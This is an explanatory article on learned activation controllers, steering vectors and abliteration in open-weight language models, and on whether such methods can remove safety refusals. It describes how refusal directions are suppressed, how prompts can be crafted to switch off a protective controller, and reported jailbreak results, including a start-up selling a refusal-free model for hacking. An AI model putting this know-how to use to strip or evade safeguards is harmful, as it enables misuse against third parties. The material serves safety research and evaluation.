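# Learned activation controllers and the misuse of open-weight language models

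## What is an activation controller, and who can attach one to a model?

A learned activation controller is a small trained module that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and changes it to alter what the model writes. Much of the published work on these controllers aims at safety, for instance at making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, but the same mechanism can also serve other aims. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods that change a model's internal state, describes these methods in its ethics statement as "dual use" because the same intervention can help a researcher analyse a model or induce unwanted behaviour.

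Attaching a controller requires access to the model's internals, which in practice mostly means having the weights. The weights are the numbers set by training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Others keep their models closed and let customers use them only through a website or programming interface. Those customers can only send and receive text, so they can't attach a controller. The company running a closed model could attach one, as could someone who stole the weights.

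Releasing a model's weights is hard to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing their copies.

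### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this process that most later work uses. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. At any point, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats with one more token in the text.

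A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, they differ for every text. Layers communicate by adding to a shared vector. Outside software can add to this vector too, and the later layers receive only the total. Elhage and colleagues point out that added information stays in the vector unless a later layer actively removes it. An addition made halfway through the layers can therefore still affect the output.

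Refusal also comes from training. A model first learns from a huge body of text, some of it dangerous, and its developer then trains it to decline certain requests. The second step leaves much of the knowledge in place. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which determines which requests it will fulfill. Most of the interventions discussed below act on disposition.

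Researchers have traced some of a model's behaviours to directions in its activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal, truthfulness and sentiment as examples from earlier studies. The refusal direction is the one that best separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. It is an approximation, and pushing activations along such directions doesn't always work, as that paper's title suggests.

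### The steering formula

The simplest way to push a model along a direction is to add a fixed vector to its residual stream:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some layer for some token, v is the direction, a is a number that sets the strength of the change, and h' is the vector that the following layers receive. A real residual-stream vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three, with h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (1, 0, −1). With a = 2, the sum is (4, −1, 1). With a = −2, it is (0, −1, 5), a change of the same size in the opposite direction. With a = 0, the vector stays at (2, −1, 3) and the model runs as it normally would.

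The direction v is often calculated by subtraction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models come to respond in different modes, the researchers averaged the activations for examples that showed the behaviour of interest, subtracted the average for the other examples, and scaled the difference to a standard length. They varied a and used the run with a = 0 as the control. A direction found this way is a steering vector, meaning the same v is applied at the same strength to every input.

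### Four ways to change a released model

Steering is one of four broad ways to alter the behaviour of a model after its release.

| Way | What changes | What the person keeps | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The text the model receives, or the opening words of its answer | A piece of text | Leave the text out |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small adapter attached to them, through further training | New weights or an adapter file | Detach the adapter if it is still separate; otherwise return to the original weights |
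| Abliteration | The weights, through a direct edit that removes the refusal direction | New weights | Return to the original weights |
| Activation steering | The activations, while the model runs | A vector or a trained module, with the code that applies it | Set the strength to zero, or run the model without the code |

Anyone can change a model's input, including customers of closed models. Someone with a private copy can also write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue from there. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats changing the input and changing the model's internal representations as two routes to the same goal, both of which act at run time and leave the weights unchanged.

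For safety testing, though, the routes differ greatly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests which only vary the input give a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Nobody can try every possible input, and people who hold the weights can attack the model in other ways. The study therefore compared five input attacks with six that altered activations or weights.

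Fine-tuning is further training, and people do it for many innocent reasons. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish accidental from malicious tampering in *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight models. A developer who adapts a model to a harmless task can weaken its refusals unintentionally. Someone else may train it on harmful examples to weaken them deliberately, and the two may end up with similar models.

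In its narrow sense, abliteration is a permanent edit that removes the refusal direction from a model's weights. It needs no further training, and the edited model behaves differently for anyone who runs it, without extra software. *Guardrails Under Test* uses the word more loosely, for any removal of a model's capacity to refuse. According to that article, abliteration is imprecise, and abliterated models can perform measurably worse than the originals.

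Activation steering leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. It relies on separate software that must run alongside the model, so a person who copies only the weights gets the original behaviour. Hossain and colleagues still count steering as tampering, which they define as modifying either a model's weights or its internal representations. That seems right for safety purposes, since the model's behaviour affects a victim in the same way whether or not the weights changed.

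### What makes a controller "learned"

A learned controller differs from other kinds of steering in that it has trained parameters of its own and its effect on the activations depends on the input.

A controller computes a value of a in the formula for each input, whereas a steering vector uses the same value every time. Suppose a controller has been trained for safety and v is the refusal direction. For a question about baking bread, it might return a = 0, so that h stays at (2, −1, 3) and the model answers normally. For a request to draft a blackmail letter, it might return a = 2 and push the model towards refusing. In *Guiding Giants*, Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025) built a controller of this type. It is a small neural network that reads the model's activations on a prompt and sets how strongly to push them along a precomputed refusal direction, while the model's own weights stay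 frozen.

Many methods have trained parameters or depend on the input, but not both. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of steering a model in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* One of them finds a vector by training and then adds that same vector to every input. Because it doesn't depend on the input, it is a steering vector. Hegazy and colleagues describe an earlier method that does depend on the input, but it uses a rule instead of a trained network to switch the steering on for some kinds of prompt and off for others. Other methods among the 23 meet both conditions. One has a trained gate that varies the steering strength from token to token, and another has an auxiliary network that reads the activations and a written description of the goal, then produces a new vector each time.

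The two properties do not fully separate controllers from fine-tuning adapters, which also have trained parameters and affect the activations in a way that varies with the input. An adapter differs in that it amounts to a change in the weights, and its owner can merge it into them permanently. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, classing adapters with full fine-tuning as baselines that do not operate directly on the model's representations.

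The word "controller" can also mislead. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use it as control engineers do, to mean a formula that corrects a system according to its error, as a thermostat does with temperature. By their analysis, popular steering methods are already controllers of the simplest type. A method can be a controller in this sense without having a trained module that reads the input.

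### Who holds the changed model

How much harm an altered model can do, and who might notice, depends a good deal on who has the model. Three situations differ enough that evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

**A person who changes their own copy** of a model knows what they are running, so the harm falls mainly on others, such as the target of a fraud or the victims of an attack that the model helped to plan. Hardly anyone is in a position to notice the change. *Guardrails Under Test* observes that private hardware involves no account, no logging, no content filter and no provider who could withdraw access. Casper and colleagues note that a user who has the model can also trivially disable any filters the developer shipped with it. Outsiders would learn of the change from its consequences, if at all. The ability to switch a controller off is little more than a convenience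 for this person.

**A person passes a changed model or an add-on to unsuspecting people.** This puts the recipients at risk, along with anyone who relies on what they build. Casper and colleagues explain that open-weight models are exposed to this because they often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions. This gives a single actor more chances to slip in a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who was responsible. The recipients hold the files and can examine them. So can the platforms that host models for download, although Casper and colleagues report that these platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. For someone with bad intentions, a controller has the drawback that the recipient must accept and run an extra component as well as the weights.

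When a company serves a changed model, its customers see only the answers and cannot inspect the model. The company can see what they ask, and could keep records or refuse service. Customers may be the victims if the company hides the change, but if it advertises the change, they are buying it knowingly and the risk moves to third parties.

At least one company already runs this kind of business openly. In September 2026 the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported, in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), that a start-up had removed the refusals from a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model and offered it for work such as offensive hacking and security testing. The service kept some limits, including a block on text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that American companies were selling dangerous functions without any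 oversight. Outsiders could object because the company had announced what it was doing, and they would have much less evidence about a firm that altered a model quietly.

### Direct and indirect evidence

商傳媒 describes the start-up's method as an edit to the weights. The case shows that a market exists for models without refusals, but it doesn't show whether a learned controller could produce such a model. Some studies provide direct evidence because they tested a learned controller, but most of the research tested a fixed steering vector or a weight edit, so its evidence about controllers is indirect.

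Indirect evidence is much more common, and test suites add little direct evidence about learned controllers. Casper and colleagues say that a full assessment of an open-weight model should cover steering, editing, pruning and other interventions besides fine-tuning. Yet they find that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes by someone who holds the weights. Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* are forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal representations. Che and colleagues used six tampering attacks, including two on internal representations, but neither of those two is a learned controller.

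Indirect evidence applies to controllers better on some questions than on others. A controller that returned the same strength for every input would be a steering vector, so a controller can in principle do whatever a steering vector can do at the same place and along the same direction. Only an experiment can show whether training would produce such a controller. Evidence of failures applies less well, because a fixed push may ruin a model's ordinary answers by acting on all of them, and a controller might avoid that by staying inactive most of the time. The analogy is weakest for detection, since abliteration changes the weights in a way that anyone with the original model can find by comparison, and a controller leaves the weights unchanged.

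Hegazy and colleagues tested a learned controller, but they trained it to make models refuse more. Their results are direct evidence that a small module can change how much a model refuses from one input to the next. They don't establish that a module trained to reduce refusals would work equally well, or how it would affect the quality of the answers.

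## How does a learned controller decide when to intervene?

Weighted Activation Steering, a method from Hegazy and colleagues, uses a controller that is easy to analyze because its two functions are separate. The refusal direction determines what effect the steering has, and a small network determines how strongly to steer.

### From the prompt to the push

While the model processes the prompt as usual, added software copies the residual-stream vector for one token, such as the last token of the prompt, at several layers. The software joins the copies into one list of numbers, which is the controller's input. The model has processed the whole prompt by the last token, so a list taken there carries a lot of information about what the user wants.

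The list goes into a multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest and plainest kinds of neural network. Each of its hidden units computes a weighted sum of the whole list and replaces a negative result with zero. The output layer computes weighted sums of the hidden units and returns a single number s, the overall strength, together with one weight w for each layer of the language model. A function called the sigmoid squeezes these weights into the range between 0 and 1. The residual stream at each layer then changes as follows:

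h' = h + s·w·α·d

This is the earlier steering formula with d in place of v and s·w·α in place of a. The direction d has length one. The constant α scales the overall strength of the steering. The operator sets it by hand and can change it without retraining.

Most researchers calculate d from activations, by contrasting requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. Hegazy and colleagues instead contrasted two vocabularies, using the model's output embeddings, the vectors against which the model scores each possible next token. They averaged the vectors for phrases typical of refusals, subtracted the average for phrases typical of helpful answers, and applied the resulting "refusal direction" at every layer.

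The controller network is much smaller than the model it controls. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A controller that reads ten of those layers therefore has 40,960 inputs. If it has 1,024 hidden units, it needs about 42 million weights to connect every input to every hidden unit, and about 34,000 more for the output layer. The total is roughly 0.5% of the model's eight billion parameters.

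### Training on labelled prompts

To train the controller, Hegazy and colleagues ran the unmodified language model on two sets of prompts and stored its activations. The harmful prompts came from a dataset that Anthropic had released, and the benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The target for s was 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every benign one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared miss on each set:

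loss = average of (s − 1)² over harmful prompts + average of s² over benign prompts

Suppose a partly trained controller returns s = 0.9 for a request to draft a blackmail letter and s = 0.1 for a question about baking bread. Each prompt contributes 0.01, so the loss on the pair is 0.02. A controller that returned 0.5 for both would have a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and training would raise its output for the blackmail request and lower it for the baking question.

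Suppose h = (2, −1, 3) and d = (0.6, 0, −0.8) at a layer where w = 0.5, with α = 2. For the blackmail request, s·w·α = 0.9 and h' = (2.54, −1, 2.28). For the bread question, s·w·α = 0.1 and h' = (2.06, −1, 2.92). The controller pushes both activations in the same direction, but nine times as far for the blackmail request. The push for the bread question is small but nonzero, and it recurs at every layer.

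This loss does not depend on what the language model goes on to write. The network learns to classify prompts, and its confidence is also used as a steering strength. A controller could therefore reach a loss of zero and still steer badly if d were a poor direction or α were the wrong size. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that a bad vector would undermine the method. They also point out that an attacker could write a harmful prompt whose activations resemble those of benign prompts, which would reduce s to nearly zero and turn off the safeguard.

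Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that this controller applies one strength to the whole input. If a prompt looks harmless and only the answer turns harmful, a strength fixed at the start cannot increase in response.

### What it did to refusals and ordinary tasks

The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows give the percentage of prompts refused, and the others give the percentage of correct answers.

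| Test | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts from real conversations) | 32.0 | 93.0 |
| In-the-wild jailbreaks (prompts that people wrote to get round refusals) | 12.2 | 78.9 |
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 91.5 | 98.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 63.0 | 60.8 |

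The gains on ToxicChat and the jailbreaks are large, and AdvBench left little room for improvement, but the refusal counts may be inflated. The main text attributes them to GPT-4o acting as judge. According to the appendix, the primary method was a search for listed refusal phrases, with GPT-4o as a second check for subtler cases. The same phrases were used to construct d, so the model was pushed towards the phrases that were then counted, and a reply that apologises and then complies might pass as a refusal. This seems unlikely to explain all of the 61-point rise, but it may account for some of it.

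The controller had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary work. In AlpacaEval, where a judge compares two models' answers to general requests, the controlled model won 49.8% of the time against the original, effectively a tie. Mistral-7B's performance dropped more, with its HellaSwag score falling from 69.8% to 65.4% and its MMLU score from 57.1% to 54.2%. Hegazy and colleagues call the impact minimal, which is fair for Llama-3.1-8B but understates the drop for Mistral-7B.

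Doubling α raised refusals on ToxicChat only from 93.0% to 95.1%, while the AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 49.8% to 42.1%. This drop would be expected if benign prompts always receive a little of the push, as the bread question did.

### Does training reach the layer weights?

The loss contains s but not w. The output layer computes s from the hidden units with one set of parameters and the layer weights w with another, so changing the second set affects neither s nor the loss. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to that parameter, and the gradient for the second set is zero. Those parameters should stay at their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training includes a general penalty on large parameters.

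Hegazy and colleagues say that the controller learns the layer weights, w, "implicitly through the shared hidden layer", and according to their appendix, only s had a target. Training does change the hidden units, and w changes with them, but under the published loss the mapping from hidden units to layer weights remains arbitrary.

The weights that Hegazy and colleagues report look much like the output of an untrained layer. The sigmoid turns an input of zero into 0.5, and the average layer weight was 0.509. Averages for particular layers and kinds of harm ranged from about 0.3 to 0.65. They interpret the different patterns across kinds of harm as a sign of specialisation, but random parameters would also produce different patterns, because different prompts produce different values of z.

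One experiment suggests that the layer weights are not arbitrary. Replacing them with a uniform 0.5 reduced refusals from 93.0% to 71.8% on ToxicChat and from 78.9% to 58.6% on the jailbreaks, a surprisingly large drop if the weights were arbitrary. Random starting weights that happened to favour layers where steering works well might explain the drop, as might a difference between the released code and the published loss. Training several controllers from different random starts would largely settle this, since arbitrary weights should give a new layer pattern each time. Until someone does that, it is safer to treat s as learned but not to assume that w is.

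A controller can choose which layers to steer for each input if it is trained to make that choice. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a small network solely to predict, from an encoding of the prompt, which layer to steer.

### Rules and feedback in place of a network

A system can also switch steering on and off without a trained network. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CAST, which uses a behaviour vector that pushes towards refusal and a condition vector that represents a type of prompt, such as harmful ones. The software measures how closely the activations line up with the condition vector and compares the result with a cut-off. If the test is met, the software applies the behaviour vector at full strength from then on, and otherwise it does not steer.

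With h = (2, −1, 3) and a condition vector (1, 0, 0), the alignment (the cosine of the angle between the two) is 2/√14, or about 0.53. If the push is applied when alignment is above the cut-off, it would be switched on at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.6. A search over labelled examples finds the cut-off, the layer to check, and whether the push should apply above or below the cut-off.

On one Qwen model, CAST raised the refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts, and only from zero to 2.2% for harmless ones. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with weak refusals of its own, the rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Lee and colleagues could also combine conditions with "or", or confine a model to one subject, such as health. In their own comparison, after limited tuning of CAST, Hegazy and colleagues found it faster than their controller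 but less effective at raising refusals.

A threshold can determine how strongly to intervene as well as whether to intervene. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that compare each token's activation with a boundary between honest and dishonest activations and change only those on the dishonest side. One method moves these activations to their mirror image across the boundary. If the boundary is at 1, an activation at −2 moves to 4, while one at 0.9 moves only to 1.1. The size of the push is always twice the distance from the boundary, so no learned gate is needed to set it. The selective methods preserved the models' general abilities better than a uniform push and led to less repetitive text in long conversations.

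Such rules differ little from a learned controller, since their boundary or cut-off must be fitted to data. But in CAST and in Herbster and colleagues' methods, a designer wrote the formula that turns a measurement into a strength, so these methods are indirect evidence about controllers that learn the strength in training.

Feedback controllers follow a formula too, but they react to an error that they measure as they go. The standard formula, called PID control, adds three terms, and *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to models that move robots:

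strength = P × (current error) + I × (sum of all errors so far) + D × (change in error since the last step)

If the error is 4 at the first step and 2 at the second, with P = 0.5, I = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the strength at the second step is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. The second term, which is based on the sum of the errors, keeps adding strength when a small error persists, and the last term reduces it when the error is already shrinking.

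The simplest controllers, which Nguyen and colleagues say include common steering methods, use only the P term and always leave some error uncorrected. To address this, they added the other two terms. Their controller works across the model's layers instead of across time, and it averages the error over examples. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, scored the model's outputs on a batch of prompts, for example for refusal, and adjusted a single strength setting until the average score reached a chosen target. The locations and directions of the intervention stayed fixed.

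A feedback controller needs to measure the model's behaviour while adjusting it, and it can correct its own mistakes. Weighted Activation Steering, by Hegazy and colleagues, works in nearly the opposite way. Its network intervenes based on a prediction from the prompt and has no way to detect whether the model refused.

### A matrix that leaves benign prompts alone

The push on the bread question in the worked example is an error that training reduces without removing. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried to remove it by construction. Their method multiplies the activations by a learned matrix Δ to get the push:

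h' = h + λ·Δh

Here λ is a fixed strength. The matrix should make Δh zero for benign prompts and equal to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

The controller meets the first demand with an idea from linear algebra, the null space. Suppose the activations of all benign training prompts have a zero in third place, like (2, −1, 0). A matrix that uses only the third number then returns zero for all of them. If the harmful prompts have a 3 in third place, like (2, −1, 3), and r = (1, 0, −1), then a matrix that multiplies the third number by r/3 returns exactly r for a harmful prompt and zero for a benign one. A prompt with 1.5 in third place would get half of r.

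In real activations, the unused directions do not line up with single entries in the list. Sheng and colleagues find those directions by decomposing a matrix built from many benign activations, then fit the rest by regularised least squares. The result still counts as a learned controller, although this standard method gives the answer in one formula.

The guarantee covers only the benign prompts in the sample. A new kind of harmless question may well have a nonzero value in the third place, and the controller would then apply a push proportional to that value. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues raise the related concern that the matrix may overfit a small sample because it has so many parameters.

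Neither AlphaSteer nor CAST was consistently better at reducing toxic text in a comparison across three models, which set the same limit on how much each method could harm ordinary performance. On a small Qwen model, both methods cut toxic outputs from 25.5% to about 11.4%. AlphaSteer did better on a Gemma model (6.9% against 14.1%), and CAST did better on a larger Qwen model (11.1% against 16.3%). AlphaSteer was designed for refusal, so reducing toxicity may not be the task it does best.

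### Learning the direction but not the strength

So far d has been a difference of averages or something close to it. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) learn d instead. They use a recursive feature machine, which starts from labelled prompts and the activations they produce at a given layer.

The method first fits a predictor that estimates whether a prompt contains some concept by comparing its activations with those of the training prompts, giving closer ones more weight. At each training prompt, it then computes the predictor's gradient with respect to the activations, which is the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction most. Multiplying each entry of a gradient by every entry of the same gradient gives a table of numbers, and the average of these tables shows which directions matter to the prediction. The method uses this average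 to change how it measures closeness, so that differences in important directions count for more, and fits the predictor again. After a few rounds, the direction in which the average table is largest becomes the concept vector.

If each activation has two numbers and the gradients are (2, 0) and (2, 1), the average table has rows (4, 1) and (1, 0.5). Its main direction is roughly (0.97, 0.26), so the guess depends mostly on the first number and a little on the second.

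Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding a concept vector at each layer. They choose the strength once for each concept and model and keep it constant, so their method doesn't decide when to intervene. Their results, including those on harmful and dishonest output, are therefore indirect evidence about learned controllers.

### Training through the model's own answers

Three of the same researchers later helped to supply the missing half. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction fixed and learned the strength. At each layer the strength is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

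a = c·h + b

If c = (0.5, 0, −0.5) and b = 1, then h = (2, −1, 3) gives a = 0.5, and a later token with h = (0, −1, 4) gives a = −1. The strength a can therefore change in both size and sign from one token to the next. For Llama-3.1-8B, c and b together contain 4,097 numbers per layer, or about 131,000 across all layers, which is about 1/320 of the 42 million estimated above.

The bigger difference is that the gate is trained end to end, on prompts paired with the answers the researchers want. With the gate active and its own weights frozen, the language model predicts each token of the wanted answer, and the loss is high when it gives that token a low probability. The error signal passes back through the frozen layers to c and b. Training therefore favors a gate that makes the wanted text more likely through steering, whether or not it sorts prompts well.

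Hsu and colleagues compared their gate, which is trained end to end, with a fixed steering strength and with the gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, a per-token classifier that learns to recognise when to steer, much as Weighted Activation Steering does. Across 11 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same steering directions, average accuracy was 83.6% for the end-to-end gate, 75.4% for the classifier gate and 73.8% for the fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues conclude that adapting the strength helps little by itself, and that the gain comes from training the gate end to end. This counts against the design of Hegazy and colleagues, although the comparison did not include their controller.

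The advantage over a fixed strength varied widely across tasks and was largest on those such as step-by-step mathematics. On refusing toxic requests, the end-to-end gate averaged 94.5% over four models and the fixed strength 95.0%. A fixed strength is therefore enough if the only aim is more refusals, but intervening selectively helps on prompts that the model should answer.

When Hsu and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random directions, steering at a fixed strength scored only 24.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, while the learned gate still reached 63.1%. On six of the 11 tasks, including the refusal of toxic requests, random directions worked nearly as well as the concept vectors. The gate can evidently learn a useful pattern of interventions along almost any direction, so the direction's meaning is a poor guide to what the controller as a whole does.

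A gate trained end to end, together with the push it controls, may need an extra penalty to learn when to intervene. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version of their gate this way. When the loss only rewarded moving toxic examples towards non-toxic ones, the gate stayed almost fully on for everything, so they had to add a penalty for changing the activations of neutral examples. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, by Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), gates trained only on wanted answers tended instead to fade towards doing nothing, so the researchers added a penalty that pulled the strength towards a value known to work.

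Their October 2026 study is the broadest test of such gates, covering nine models, nine languages and seven behaviours, including refusal, each steered in both directions. A gate reduces the damage that steering does to ordinary performance but does not eliminate it. On two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge tests was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with a single learned gate and 62.3% with a single fixed strength.

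Gurgurov and colleagues also ran two gates at once, one for the language of the answer and one for a behaviour. Gates trained separately scored 64.8 out of 100, because each then received activations that the other had already altered. Gates trained together scored 82.5, compared with 72.4 for a written instruction to the model and 49.6 for fixed strengths. Someone who wants several effects therefore has to train the gates together.

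### Why the design is dual-use

In Weighted Activation Steering, s measures how closely a prompt's activations resemble those of the examples labelled 1. The people who assembled the training set chose harmful prompts for those examples and chose d to point towards refusal. The equations for the network, the loss and the update would be the same whatever the labels stood for and wherever d pointed.

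The same holds for the other designs. AlphaSteer's designers choose the prompts in the benign set, and its algebra protects those prompts from steering. An end-to-end gate learns from the answers its trainers supply. Hsu and colleagues used the same method to train gates for refusing toxic requests and for answering requests that a model would normally refuse, both of which are among their 11 tasks. Their gates also worked well along random directions, so checking a controller's steering direction would not establish its purpose.

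Most of the inventors acknowledge that their methods could be misused. Hegazy and colleagues warn that malicious objectives or biased data could turn their method to censorship or manipulation. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues name censorship and jailbreaking, but argue that the risk belongs to activation steering in general, because their gate only controls when an existing steering push is applied and adds no new capability for harm. This is true of the push, but it understates what the gate contributes. The gate's whole benefit is that the model works normally when the push is off, which is as useful to someone with bad aims as to anyone else.

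The equations are the same whatever purpose the controller serves, but training has already shaped the model they act on, so it may be harder to steer toward some behaviors than others.

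## Can a controller remove a model's refusals?

A controller can probably remove a model's refusals, although few researchers have tested this directly. In three studies from 2026, researchers used a controller, or something close to one, to make a model refuse less. In the two discussed in the last section, Hsu and colleagues included answering normally refused requests among their 11 tasks, and Gurgurov and colleagues steered refusal both up and down. Lower refusal was only one part of a broad average in both studies, so we can't tell from the headline scores how completely the gates removed refusals.

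Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, tested the question more directly. On models hardened against attempts to get round their refusals, they raised the average harmfulness score from 6% to 70%. Their trained component reads the activations on each input, but a formula written by the researchers converts that reading into a steering strength. The method is therefore a borderline case of a learned controller, like those of Herbster and colleagues. Chen, Dong and Xie tested bare models, without the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial chatbot.

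Sheng and colleagues tested a controller with the opposite aim, strengthening refusals, against an attacker who knew how it worked and optimised prompts against it. The model withstood 95.5% of these attacks, compared with 79.5% under a fixed refusal vector and 57.5% without steering. The learned controller had a large effect on refusal, but this is only weak evidence of how well one could remove refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can also delete a protective controller.

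### Refusing less in one field only

A method closely related to controllers has removed refusals selectively. In *Palette*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer vetted professionals' questions in one sensitive field while still refusing harmful requests in all others. They trained a small adapter to imitate a push away from refusal on prompts from the permitted field and to change nothing on other prompts. The adapter becomes part of the weights, so it counts as fine-tuning here, but a controller could be trained for the same goal.

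The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused when the researchers permitted only chemistry. CAST is the cut-off method of Lee and colleagues.

| Field of the request | Original model | With CAST | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (permitted) | 96.4 | 22.5 | 7.2 |
| Biosecurity | 93.3 | 46.1 | 75.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 98.0 | 49.6 | 98.7 |
| General harmful requests | 99.3 | 79.1 | 97.7 |

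CAST removed most refusals in chemistry, but it also halved them in two unpermitted fields. The adapter was far more precise, although refusals in biosecurity still fell by 18 points. The model's general performance hardly changed with the adapter (69.2, against 69.8 for the original). A trained component can therefore learn where to stop refusing, and can do this much better than a simple cut-off.

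Tan and colleagues intend the provider to keep the adapters on its own servers and check users' credentials before granting access. Nobody can enforce that arrangement on a private copy of an open-weight model.

### One refusal direction or several?

The rest of the evidence is indirect. Most of it builds on work from 2024, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), they showed this in 13 chat models. Adding the direction made the models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusals while leaving most other behaviour intact.

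Later researchers have disputed how complete that account is. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several directions contribute to refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied refusals unrelated to safety, such as those that occur when a request lacks information, exceeds the model's abilities or treats the model as a person. They calculated a refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts and measured the angles between them. The typical cosine was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Most pairs were therefore about 55 to 65 degrees apart, which makes them clearly different directions.

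The directions behaved almost identically when Joad and colleagues pushed along them. With each one, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as the push got stronger. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

Removing a direction gave a less uniform result. When the safety direction was removed, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This makes the dispute less important for misuse. Refusal has a complicated internal structure, but removing a single direction appears to be enough to disable most safety refusals, at least in the three fairly small models that Joad and colleagues tested. Young makes a similar point, that several directions may represent refusal even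 if disabling it doesn't require removing them all.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds, as its subtitle puts it, that chain-of-thought disrupts simple steering of refusal, so refusals may be harder to remove from models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

 

Much of the evidence in this section comes from models that answer without reasoning first, so a fixed push to the activations may have less effect on models that do reason first than this evidence suggests.

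### What fixed steering has achieved

In February 2026 *Science* published a demonstration in which Beaglehole and his co-authors used fixed vectors to steer 512 concepts in some of the largest open-weight models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that one model explained how to use cocaine when the researchers weakened the concept of refusal. With refusal weakened, a model also produced Social Security numbers, although it is unclear whether these were real. When the researchers strengthened conspiracy thinking instead, a model attributed a satellite image of the Earth to a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat, and another answer included the claim that the COVID vaccine is poisonous.

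These striking examples don't show how often the method works. The researchers also wrote that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", but they were describing steering in general, so this doesn't show that refusals are getting easier to remove. They could not test closed models such as Claude. They listed adapting the push to specific inputs as a next step.

In a small test reported in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) steered one coding model with seven billion parameters away from refusing. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. On 30 cybersecurity requests, the rate rose from about 10% (roughly three requests) to 63% (19 requests).

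### Losing refusals by accident

People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models from three families with fixed vectors for nine behaviours, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack prompt raised it to 80%.

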